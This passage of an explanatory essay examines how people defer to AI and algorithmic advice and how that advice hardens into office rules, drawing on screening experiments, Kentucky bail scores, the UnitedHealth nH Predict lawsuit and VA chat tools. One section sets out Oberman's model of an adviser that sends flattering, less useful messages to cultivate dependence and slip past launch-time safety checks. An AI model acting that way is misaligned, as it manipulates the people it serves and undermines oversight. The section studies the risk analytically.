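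In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) measured deference to a language model in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 screeners to decide which of 48 real submissions to a health equity competition should go on to the next round. They randomly assigned screeners to work alone, to see GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each submission, or to see the recommendation with a written rationale. Because the assignment was random, differences in the results are very likely due to what the screeners saw.

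Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than screeners who had no help. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended failure on an objective criterion, which a screener could check against facts. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale.

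*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners who had help from GPT-4 were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. Not all agreement is deference, since screeners can reach the same decision as the model on their own. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, puts agreement at about 75% among screeners who saw a recommendation and 54% among those who did not. If those figures are right, seeing the recommendation changed perhaps one decision in five.

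The team's findings on whether the advice helped have changed. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with help made better decisions than the screeners who worked alone, and the rationales added nothing. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which the bare recommendations improved decisions and the recommendations with rationales did not. There, the rationales led people to reject submissions that an expert panel would have advanced, and discouraged them from overriding GPT-4 when it was wrong. Both versions measure quality by agreement with experts, which is a reasonable standard for screening but doesn't establish which projects would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also an old model. A better one would make fewer mistakes, so following it would do less harm on average, though its rationales might also be more persuasive.

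The bare recommendation is like an oracle's answer in that it comes without reasons. On objective criteria, people followed it as much as they followed a recommendation with reasons, as the theory of apparent objectivity would predict. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation more when it came with written reasons. Here it seems to matter that the model can sound like a thoughtful colleague, which gives some support to the human-like half of Barisione's account.

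A simpler explanation, though, is that some screeners may have thought the rationale over and been persuaded by it. Screeners can check objective criteria in the submission itself, so a rationale adds little, but for subjective criteria it may be the only argument they have. A rationale from a human colleague might have worked equally well. The experiment had no group that saw the same text under a human name, so it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the source.

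It cannot test the theory of organizational rules either, because every screener worked under the same rules and was free to disagree. It does show that a model can influence decisions considerably even when no rule requires people to follow it.

People sometimes follow bad advice from a model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that a model's biased recommendations altered people's decisions in a résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants. But a convincing explanation does not always produce agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical explanations of another AI system's decisions into stories. General readers found the stories more convincing than the technical explanations in at least 90% of cases, but the stories did not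 change how often they agreed with the system.

Expertise may offer some protection against relying too heavily on a model. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people relied too heavily on AI advice when it came with explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Lane and colleagues found no such difference between experts and others, but they counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, a much looser standard than a medical career.

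### Where people discount machine advice

A theory of deference also has to explain the many cases in which people refuse to defer. Most of the studies that Yasseri and colleagues review on this point predate ChatGPT, so they concern scores, other algorithms and imagined machines. The review gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

The findings are mixed. People sometimes accept automated recommendations with too little scrutiny, but Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people may also discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's under some conditions, especially for analysis and prediction.

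Whether people defer to a model depends partly on the subject of the decision. People accept machines more readily for tasks that look like calculation, optimization or prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral evaluation. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people were reluctant to accept a machine as a legitimate maker of moral decisions because they thought it lacked empathy, intentions and moral understanding.

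This pattern fits the theory of apparent objectivity well. If people defer to machines because machines seem to calculate impartially, they should defer less when a question doesn't seem to be a matter of calculation. The pattern is a problem for the theory of charisma, because a prophet's word should count most on moral questions. Barisione could answer that the older machines were not human-like enough, since a model acts as if it understands, unlike a thermostat or a credit score. That reply is fair, so studies from 2018 cannot settle the question for models. In some more recent experiments, a model's advice has shifted users' moral views.

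The chat logs are compatible with the older experiments, even though many of the troubling conversations with Claude were about relationships and other personal matters. The experiments tested whether participants in general would accept a machine's moral judgment, while the logs come from people who had already chosen to ask for one. Most people could reject moral advice from a machine while a minority seek it out every day.

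An older experiment separated the effect of what a machine did from the effect of what people thought it was. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Some played with a person and some with a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners did not know they were bots, so the machine label itself reduced cooperation. The game involved cooperation and not advice, so it doesn't show that people would discount a model's judgment in the same way, but it does show how to measure the effect of a source.

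### Deference and saving time

None of these experiments separates deference from the wish to save time. Accepting a model's draft saves the work of writing one, and accepting a recommendation saves the work of checking the file. Niu's argument about the Ming secretaries relied on the same point, and it holds even if the person approving the draft doesn't think its writer is exceptional.

Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse use and found that those who clicked more on GPT-4's recommendations to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override them, particularly when the recommendations came with a rationale. One interpretation is that many of the people who went along with GPT-4 had not looked closely. But the causation could run the other way, since a screener who already disagreed would have a reason to click around for evidence.

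A better test would show people the same recommendation under different labels (a model, a colleague, a simple formula) and vary how much effort it took to check. If people followed the model more often than the colleague even when checking was quick and the answer mattered to them, that would be good evidence of deference. If the label made no difference and people followed any recommendation when they were busy, saving time would be the better explanation. Requiring some participants to justify any override in writing would also test the theory of organizational rules.

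An employee who uses a model to save time should be willing to accept a colleague's correction, because the employee isn't particularly attached to the model's version. Someone who thinks the model knows better may defend its version against the colleague.

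## By what steps does consulting a model become a written rule?

Admiring a model or wanting to finish early can explain why one employee accepts its answer, but not why a colleague who joins two years later, and has never seen the chat, follows that answer as the office's rule. Sociologists have studied how individual decisions become shared rules since the 1960s. Their classic evidence comes from human organizations and experiments on people, and none of it involves language models, but the mechanisms they describe could easily operate in an office that uses one.

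### Habits that newcomers meet as facts

Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), imagine two strangers who begin to live together without any shared customs. Each notices what the other keeps doing, and they settle into a routine. Because they remember how it started, they can change it by talking it over. When they have children, the children never saw the routine begin and accept it as how things are done, which makes it feel more solid to the parents as well.

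Berger and Luckmann define an institution, roughly, as a habitual action that people have come to expect from anyone of a certain type. Suppose an officer named Maria checks difficult letters with ChatGPT, and her colleagues know this as her habit. The practice starts to become an institution when they expect any officer to do the same.

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, built on this idea and divided institutionalization into three stages. In habitualization, an organization develops a response to a recurring problem and puts it into its own procedures. Few outsiders know about the arrangement, and it may end when the person who runs it leaves. In objectification, decision makers in many organizations come to agree that the arrangement is worth having. In sedimentation, nearly all the organizations that might use the arrangement have adopted it, and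 it has stayed in use after the people who introduced it have gone. Tolbert and Zucker's examples of this stage include academic tenure and drinks service on planes.

Objectification depends partly on imitation. Decision makers watch one another, and as an arrangement spreads, they give less weight to their own assessments. If three agencies copy a fourth, a fifth sees four endorsements, though only one agency may have examined the idea. Champions with a stake in the arrangement also promote it by defining a general problem and presenting the arrangement as the solution. For example, advocates of civil service rules in American cities often came from elite families who had lost control of local office to immigrant-dominated political machines.

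Tolbert and Zucker don't think arrangements reach the last stage automatically, and many turn out to be fads. Reaching that stage probably requires weak opposition, continued promotion and good results that people can connect with the arrangement.

By this standard, a written policy in a single office has reached only habitualization, and perhaps not even that if nobody follows it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal structures for appearance and do their work in other ways. Tolbert and Zucker reply that a structure with no effect on behavior is hard to call institutionalized. An office can therefore have a written policy that everyone ignores, or an unwritten habit that nobody questions.

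Tolbert and Zucker mainly describe how arrangements spread between organizations, and they expect the mechanisms inside one organization to differ somewhat. In *Institutions and Their Social Construction*, Ocasio modifies Berger and Luckmann's theory to cover institutions that emerge within an organization. A rule based on a model's answer to an employee would also have to start within an organization.

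### Conclusions that travel without their doubts

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described another part of the process, which they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. For example, an inspector might hear an odd noise from a boiler, see that the pressure is near the limit, decide that the boiler is probably fine and send the manager only the word "passed".

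People later in the process can seldom check an inference, because they receive it without the evidence behind it. They have to decide how far to trust its source instead, so deference is almost unavoidable. March and Simon concluded that people who turn raw evidence into conclusions gain influence over everyone who acts on those conclusions.

With a model, doubt can disappear at more than one point. The model may confidently answer a question on which experts disagree. An employee may then delete any caveats in the answer because a letter to a customer reads better without them.

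### Zucker's experiment with a point of light

In 1977 Lynne Zucker tested whether people hold on to an arbitrary judgment longer when it seems to belong to an organization. Zucker used an illusion that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had brought into research on social influence. As Sherif explained in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, and may do so in any direction, because the viewer has nothing to compare it with. People's estimates of the movement are therefore easy to influence.

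That influence tends to wear off. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell formed small groups of mostly stooges, who reported exaggerated movement, and then replaced the members over time. The exaggeration survived several replacements after the last stooge had left, but the estimates gradually returned to normal.

Zucker's participants judged the light alongside a more experienced person, who at first was an accomplice giving the estimates that Zucker wanted to pass on. What participants heard about the situation varied:

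- In the personal influence condition, the other person was just another participant.
- In the organizational context condition, participants heard that they were working in a model organization.
- In the office condition, they also heard that the experienced member held the position of "Light Operator".

Three separate experiments tested whether participants passed the estimates on to newcomers, kept to them over time, and resisted a later attempt to change them. On all three measures, the estimates persisted most in the office condition and least with personal influence alone.

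The title created a role that someone else could take over, but it gave participants no good reason to think that its holder could see the light any better. According to Zucker (1987), theories of institutions in organizations share two elements. The first, which corresponds to this transferable role, is that the practice belongs to formal structures and does not depend on particular people. The second is that people experience the practice as a rule-like fact outside themselves.

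Zucker also argued that an institutionalized practice can persist without rewards or penalties. Penalties might even weaken it, because they show people that they could act differently.

If the result carries over to offices, a model's answer should last longer when staff know it as "the office standard" than as something a colleague got from ChatGPT. But participants had no way to discover that their estimates were wrong, whereas an office with a bad rule will probably hear complaints. Levine, Schilke and colleagues, including Zucker, point out in *Primer for Experimental Methods in Organization Theory* that no single study establishes how general a finding is.

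### Six steps in one office

Together, these theories suggest six steps from a question to a rule: a one-off question, a reused answer, a template, an expected consultation, a duty to justify departures, and a written policy. This sequence is a synthesis, not an observed law. An invented office can show how each step might lead to the next. The office decides whether customers of a city's water department have to pay late fees, which the city's rules allow it to waive for "good cause".

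A customer missed a payment because she was abroad for her brother's funeral. The officer isn't sure whether this is good cause and puts a *one-off question* to a model. The model suggests waiving the fee if a close relative died within thirty days of the due date and the customer can prove it, and adds that practice varies. The officer has an answer within a minute, so the customer gets a quick decision. Little information is lost at this point, because the chat still contains the question and the caveat, but the officer may never have formed her own opinion.

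When a colleague gets a similar request, the officer tells him the test: close relative, thirty days, proof. The *reused answer* makes her the person to ask, as March and Simon would expect. Her colleague doesn't hear that practice varies or that the thirty days came from a question about one funeral. By repeating the old answer, the office has begun to treat it as a precedent. Asking the model again would produce a fresh judgment, as with Weber's prophets.

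The supervisor then makes a *template* with boxes for the relative, the date and the proof. This makes decisions consistent and new staff easy to train. Those new staff are in the position of Berger and Luckmann's children, since they can't tell which boxes come from the city's rules and which come from a chat. Facts without a box also get lost. For example, a customer mourning the neighbor who raised her has nowhere to write down that relationship.

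Some requests don't fit the template, and officers take those back to the model. After a customer complains about inconsistent decisions, the supervisor starts asking officers whether they checked with the model. Soon *expected consultation* covers every request, easy or hard. Managers can now compare officers against a common standard. Whoever writes the standard prompt decides how to frame the question, a power Greek cities kept for themselves when they consulted Delphi. But managers can no longer tell which cases officers found hard, because officers consult the model on all of them. And since officers see the recommendation before they make up their minds, nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

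Under a *duty to justify departures*, an officer who rejects the recommendation has to explain why in writing, while an officer who accepts it writes nothing. The rule is reasonable because officers might waive fees for their friends, and a written explanation lets the supervisor check their reasons. But it also makes the recommendation the default, as in the hypothetical workplace that Yasseri and colleagues describe. Officers who follow the model are protected from blame, and the office doesn't learn of disagreements that officers think aren't worth the paperwork. If Zucker was right about penalties, the form might also encourage officers to disagree by reminding them that they are allowed to.

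Finally, a manager drafts a *written policy* that requires officers to follow the recommendation unless a supervisor approves an exception. The policy has legal-rational authority, so a new officer has to comply whatever she thinks of the model. The manager gains the power to decide which parts of the office's practice become binding. Customers may also benefit, because they can read a published rule and object to it more easily than to an unwritten habit. But they will find a thirty-day limit with no record of where it came from. A customer whose father died thirty-one days before the due date will probably assume that somebody had a reason for choosing thirty.

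### How 80 percent agreement becomes 95 percent

Requiring officers to justify departures can also produce misleading evidence in favor of the written policy. Suppose the office decides 400 requests a year, and its officers disagree with the model's recommendation in 80 of them. They actually agree with it in the other 320, or 80 percent.

An officer has to fill in a long form to depart from a recommendation. If each form takes 45 minutes, recording all 80 disagreements would take 60 hours a year. The officers file only 20 forms, and in the other 60 cases they accept a recommendation they think is wrong. The office therefore records 20 overrides and 380 agreements, a recorded agreement rate of 95 percent.

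A manager who wants to make the model's recommendations mandatory can now argue that officers already agree with 95 percent of them, so a mandate would change little. The manager may sincerely believe this. But the figure measures how often officers complied under a rule that discouraged disagreement, and the manager is using it to justify a stricter rule. If the mandate reduced overrides to 8 a year, recorded agreement would rise to 98 percent, even if no officer had changed their mind about any case.

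In the 60 cases without a form, the officers decided the question for themselves and disagreed with the model, but complied to save time. They were not deferring to the model, though anyone who looked only at the records would mistake their compliance for deference or real agreement.

Neither percentage shows how often the model was right. Suppose the officers were right in half of the 80 disagreements. Even if all 20 overrides were among those 40 cases, 20 customers would still have received a wrong decision. The form may also filter out weak objections. Officers may fight for a customer who faces losing her water supply but drop a dispute over a few dollars. In that case the form would do less harm than the numbers suggest, but the office can't find out because it doesn't record the disagreements that officers drop.

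Checking would take little effort. The office could choose 40 cases at random and let officers tick a box, anonymously and without giving reasons, if they would have decided differently. They should tick it in about 2 cases if the 95 percent figure were accurate, and in about 8 if real agreement were 80 percent.

### An adviser whose use deepens reliance

Nobody in the water office set out to make the officers dependent on a model. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) asks what would happen if an adviser benefited from dependence. The adviser can only send messages, and the person is always free to ignore them. The paper offers mathematical proofs about an idealized adviser and contains no data on real people or language models.

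The central variable is influence, ε, the share of the person's behavior that currently follows the advice. At 0, the person ignores the adviser. At 1, the adviser effectively acts through the person. Influence changes from one round of advice to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, influence rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Later gains are smaller because there is less independence left to lose. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

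In each round, the adviser either gives the most helpful answer it can, which builds no reliance, or cultivates reliance with a message that is, for example, flattering but slightly less useful. The adviser's reward is the person's approval. Cultivating reliance immediately lowers approval by an amount c. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also rate the same answer more highly, by α for each unit of influence, so cultivating reliance slightly raises approval in every later round. A discount factor, γ, determines how much those later rounds count.

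In Oberman's worked example, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1 and γ is 0.95. Influence starts each session at zero and does not fade within it. A cultivating message in the first round lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Without discounting, ten later rounds would exactly make up for that loss, but it takes longer because each round counts 5 percent less than the one before. In a fifteen-round session, the extra approval over the fourteen later rounds is worth about 0.097, slightly less than the loss. A sixteenth round brings it to about 0.102, so cultivating raises total reward. The best policy changes because the session is longer, while the adviser's reward function and abilities stay the same.

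Over sixteen rounds, influence rises only from zero to 1 percent. Only the first message is worth using to cultivate reliance, because after a second, too few rounds would remain to make up for the loss. By Oberman's formulas, the same adviser in a relationship with no fixed end would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47 percent of the person's behavior followed its advice. If γ were 0.99, it would continue until about 90 percent did.

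Oberman uses this result to criticize safety checks done only at launch. A tester could confirm that no single message changes the person's behavior by more than the current level of influence. Every later message would pass the same test, because the permitted change grows with influence. An office would make a similar mistake if it measured how much officers relied on a model only during a pilot.

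An outside limit on influence would restrict how much more control the person could lose, and frequent enough resets would remove the incentive to cultivate. Neither would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

Oberman calls the equation for influence a deliberate caricature, and it omits a lot. It assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. In practice, a person might use the advice to form a different plan, like a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. The equation also treats influence as a single number, though an officer may trust a model about deadlines and not about hardship. Bad advice never reduces influence in the equation, whereas people often stop using a machine after seeing it fail. Finally, an adviser would cultivate reliance only if it valued future approval, which may not be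 true of a model whose training rewards one good reply at a time.

The idea of influence is still useful for the water office. Influence is visible only when the officer and the model disagree, and the officers went along with the model in 60 of 80 such cases, or 75 percent. If they always followed their own judgment in such cases before the form existed, the form alone raised influence from zero to 75 percent. This increase didn't depend on the model flattering anyone or benefiting from the result. The officers still have their own opinions, so if the office dropped the form, they might soon override the model more often. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the way, would need much longer to recover.

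### What would show the six steps wrong

The steps don't have to come in this order, since parts of ChatGPT's answers apparently went straight into Bellingham's draft policy without first becoming a habit or a template. A manager can also buy a system and make its use compulsory from the first day. If dated chats, templates and policies from many offices showed that most rules began in one of these ways, the six-step route would be a minor one.

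A study that worked backward from existing policies would miss all the answers that people used once and forgot. A better study would start with several hundred one-off questions put to a model and track the answers for a few years. If answers that became templates were no more likely than others to end up as policy, the intermediate steps would explain very little.

The claims about lost information are easier to test. Researchers could ask the people who wrote a template, and people who joined later, where each requirement came from and how certain anyone had been about it. If the newcomers knew as much as the writers, the comparison with Berger and Luckmann's children would fail. Researchers could also randomly assign some offices a long override form and others a single click, and collect officers' private opinions in both groups. The account of the duty to justify departures predicts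 a larger gap between private and recorded disagreement in offices with the long form, and it would be wrong if the gap were the same in both groups.

The model may also make no difference. A senior clerk's offhand advice could go through the same six steps, and in many offices it probably has. To show that models matter, researchers would have to find that a model's answers become rules faster or more often than equally good answers from a colleague. They seem likely to become rules faster, because a model can turn an answer into a template or draft policy within seconds. It is harder to predict whether they become rules more often, since staff may be more willing to question a text from ChatGPT than one from a respected colleague.

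## Where has a machine's advice become binding in practice?

Researchers have rarely, if ever, followed a real office through all six steps. The best-documented cases of binding machine advice involve scores, which courts and insurers used long before ChatGPT. A Kentucky law required judges to use a score, but many gradually returned to their old habits. Patients of a large health insurer claim that its managers made a score binding without any law. The evidence on language models is newer and more limited, and mostly concerns models that draft texts for people to approve.

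### Kentucky's pretrial scores

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether to require money bail. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in these decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The algorithm scores the risk that a released defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date.

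The 2011 law also attached a recommendation to the score. Release without money bail became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, and a judge who departed from that default had to give a reason.

Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions stayed the same. Judges knew as much about a defendant's risk as before, so any effect had to come from the recommendations themselves. Albright found that they did affect judges' decisions. This real case closely resembles the hypothetical workplace in which identical software gains influence once its output becomes the default.

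When a risk score became mandatory in bail decisions, judges released more people without requiring them to post bail, but more than half of this effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. The share of people released this way rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, with a larger rise among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. At most about six points of that increase remained by 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

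These figures measure how often people went home without posting bail, not how often judges departed from the recommendation. That rate could also change if the police arrested different people or prosecutors brought different charges, and Kentucky switched to another scoring tool in 2013. But Ashley Spalding, a policy researcher in the state, also observed that judges were overriding the tool's findings, so their return to old habits probably explains much of the change.

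In Virginia, too, formal adoption seems to have changed less than its supporters hoped. The state tried out risk scores in the late 1990s and adopted them statewide in 2002, explicitly to reduce jail and prison populations. The American Constitution Society report's main finding is that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations that came with the scores. By Tolbert and Zucker's standard, a rule with so little effect on behavior is hardly institutionalized, even if it has been law for years.

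Judges can easily depart from a score because they can give a reason in a few words, whereas the officers in the water department had to spend 45 minutes on a form. Court administrators also usually can't discipline a judge for disagreeing with a recommendation. The risks of following one are uneven, because the mistake is public if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble.

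Judges can depart from a score, and in some American jurisdictions the pretrial officers who prepare the assessment can also override its recommendation before the case reaches the courtroom. A study that only compared recommendations with judges' decisions could miss those overrides.

The Kentucky results are a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how judges there use scores today. But Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, describe the adoption of pretrial scores as widespread and argue that the way jurisdictions have implemented them has limited their benefits.

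### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Kentucky's rule was public, and judges could depart from it with little consequence. By contrast, the patients suing UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, allege that managers punished employees for missing a target that patients never saw. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that Lokken, at 91, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall at home, and that his doctor recommended physical therapy. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used a score called nH Predict to stop paying for such care too early.

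nH Predict uses data on similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility and how much help they will need afterwards. A company called naviHealth uses it to manage these stays. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. The score therefore didn't develop out of one employee's question, as in the water department. It came as part of a purchased service.

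The claim that employees had to follow the score comes from the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehab stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the goal left almost no room for clinical judgment if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee could let one patient stay an extra week only if others left early.

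The plaintiffs also allege, again citing STAT, that the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the score, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If this is true, naviHealth went well beyond requiring employees to justify departures from the score, since even an employee with a good reason could be fired.

Another allegation, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, has spread widely. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes posts that presented it as breaking news almost three years after the patients sued. The plaintiffs base the figure on denials that were reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. The figure also doesn't measure how far the predicted number of days was from the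 number a patient needed.

UnitedHealth's lawyers give a different account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). They say that only physicians, called medical directors, can deny coverage, and that they judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs to stay. On that date, a coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director.

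The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose nH Predict estimates a 16-day stay for a patient, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A physician who never sees the estimate then decides that the patient no longer qualifies. The physician made the decision, but the estimate influenced the timing of the review. A coordinator with a target to meet would have a reason to refer the case that day instead of extending the stay. It therefore matters whether coordinators had such a target, and what happened to those who missed it, even if every denial came from a physician.

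The main evidence outside the lawsuit is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to Healthcare Dive, the staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes increased ninefold.

The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show that the score caused the increase. naviHealth took over all management of this care in 2019, so its other practices may have mattered as much. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The Senate staff examined requests for approval before care begins, while the reported 1% goal concerned how long patients stayed once admitted.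 The rise in nursing home denials is more relevant because naviHealth uses the score there.

The court has narrowed the case but has not settled these questions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law preempts them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise.

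In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. But she ordered the company to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records may be the most useful evidence still to come out, because they could show whether employees were penalized for departing from the score, and whether that changed after 2019. At a hearing noted in the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs got until October 14, 2026, to disclose their experts.

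Nobody has published how often coordinators departed from the estimate. Even if UnitedHealth releases the figure, it will be hard to interpret, because stays that closely matched the predictions could mean either that the predictions were good or that employees made the stays match.

### Drafting a rule and ordering people to follow a model

In both cases, the machine gave staff a new output for each defendant or patient. Organizations often use language models differently, by having a model draft a general rule that people then apply on their own.

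Suppose a company asks a model to write its bereavement leave policy. The model suggests three days, a manager approves the text, and employees get three days from then on. They follow the policy because the company adopted it, and it would stay the same if the company stopped using the model. If the company instead orders supervisors to ask a model about each request and follow its answer, the policy sets no number of days, and what an employee gets depends on what the model writes that day.

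A policy drafted by a model needs different checks from an order to follow a model's answers. One careful reader can catch a bad number in the draft before it takes effect, but the order needs checking for as long as it is in force, because the next answer may be worse than the last. The manager who approved the drafted policy may be the only person who deferred to the model, whereas under the order the company requires every supervisor to act as if they deferred, whatever they think.

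ChatGPT apparently supplied part of Bellingham's draft AI policy, which would govern how city staff use tools like ChatGPT. But the policy wouldn't require anyone to accept ChatGPT's answers, and neither would any of the rules in the next three cases, as far as the evidence shows.

### AI in federal rulemaking

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's model Gemini to draft federal regulations, which bind people across the United States and can carry fines for violations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, at a time when the Trump administration is trying to remove many regulations.

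A plan to use a model for drafting doesn't establish how much of any final regulation came from it, and there is no public count of how often officials reject or rewrite its drafts. But a model's text could reach the last of the six steps within hours, and look like a finished regulation before anyone has tried the idea on a single case.

The legal procedure is slower because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, respond to the important objections and explain its final choice. It usually has to do the same to repeal a rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's explanation is inadequate. Weber's later jurists provided this kind of check, which oracles lacked.

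This check works somewhat less well when a model helps write the rule. For example, a draft rule might require trucking companies to keep a certain record for 18 months, and a commenter might ask why not 12. An official who chose the number can explain the choice, well or badly. If the number came from a model, the official may have to work out a justification afterwards or ask the model for one. The model will probably produce a fluent answer, but it may have little to do with how the number got into the draft.

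That problem isn't entirely new, since agency lawyers have always had to defend numbers that a colleague picked or that survived from an older rule. An official who used a model to look for objections to the draft could also produce a better explanation than the agency would have written alone. The outcome depends on whether officials use the time saved on drafting to check their work or to publish more rules. Comparing dated drafts with the final rules and the agency's replies to comments would be a good way to find out.

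### Chatbots and clinical notes at Veterans Affairs

The best official evidence on language models in a large public organization comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. Its staff can use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters patient information and a prompt, and the tool drafts text such as a visit note.

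According to the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, VA has no way to measure how much clinicians use the tools for patient care. Two discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, but that only shows interest, since someone who posts a question about VA GPT hasn't necessarily used it on a patient's record.

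A better indication comes from an app that two employees built so colleagues could share prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the inspector general's team classified 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. VA didn't select or test the prompts.

A shared prompt works like a template, except that staff reuse the question instead of the answer. Suppose a nurse writes a prompt that asks for a note with sections on symptoms, medication and follow-up. If a colleague at another hospital borrows it, the colleague will get notes with those three sections and may not notice that none of them covers the patient's housing. The nurse then has some influence over records she will never see. The supervisor who designed the water department's form had the same sort of influence, but everyone knew who the supervisor was.

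The inspector general did not report any rule requiring clinicians to use the chat tools or accept their drafts. Clinicians can rewrite or delete any part of a draft, but nobody knows how often they do, because VA can't identify which records came from AI.

That gap matters after the note is finished, because a doctor who opens the record next month will assume a colleague established that there was "no history of chest pain." If the model invented the statement, or left out a sentence that contradicted it, the doctor has no reason to suspect this. This is another case of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. The note can therefore influence treatment even though no policy requires anyone to follow a model.

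VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation to show how large the risk might be. The study found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, which are false or invented material presented as fact. It rated 44% of them as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which implies a major hallucination rate of about 0.7%. The output also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The study didn't test VA's own tools, and newer models may well do better, but even a small error rate can mean many errors in a system that writes notes all day.

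VA's safety records can't show whether any of this has harmed a patient. The inspector general's team searched a reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without noting that a chatbot wrote the record.

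VA has much stricter rules for a similar product it is piloting, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA classes the scribe as "high-impact", so it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and extra human oversight. VA did not give the chat tools this label, although most of the shared clinical prompts were for a similar job. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write something new.

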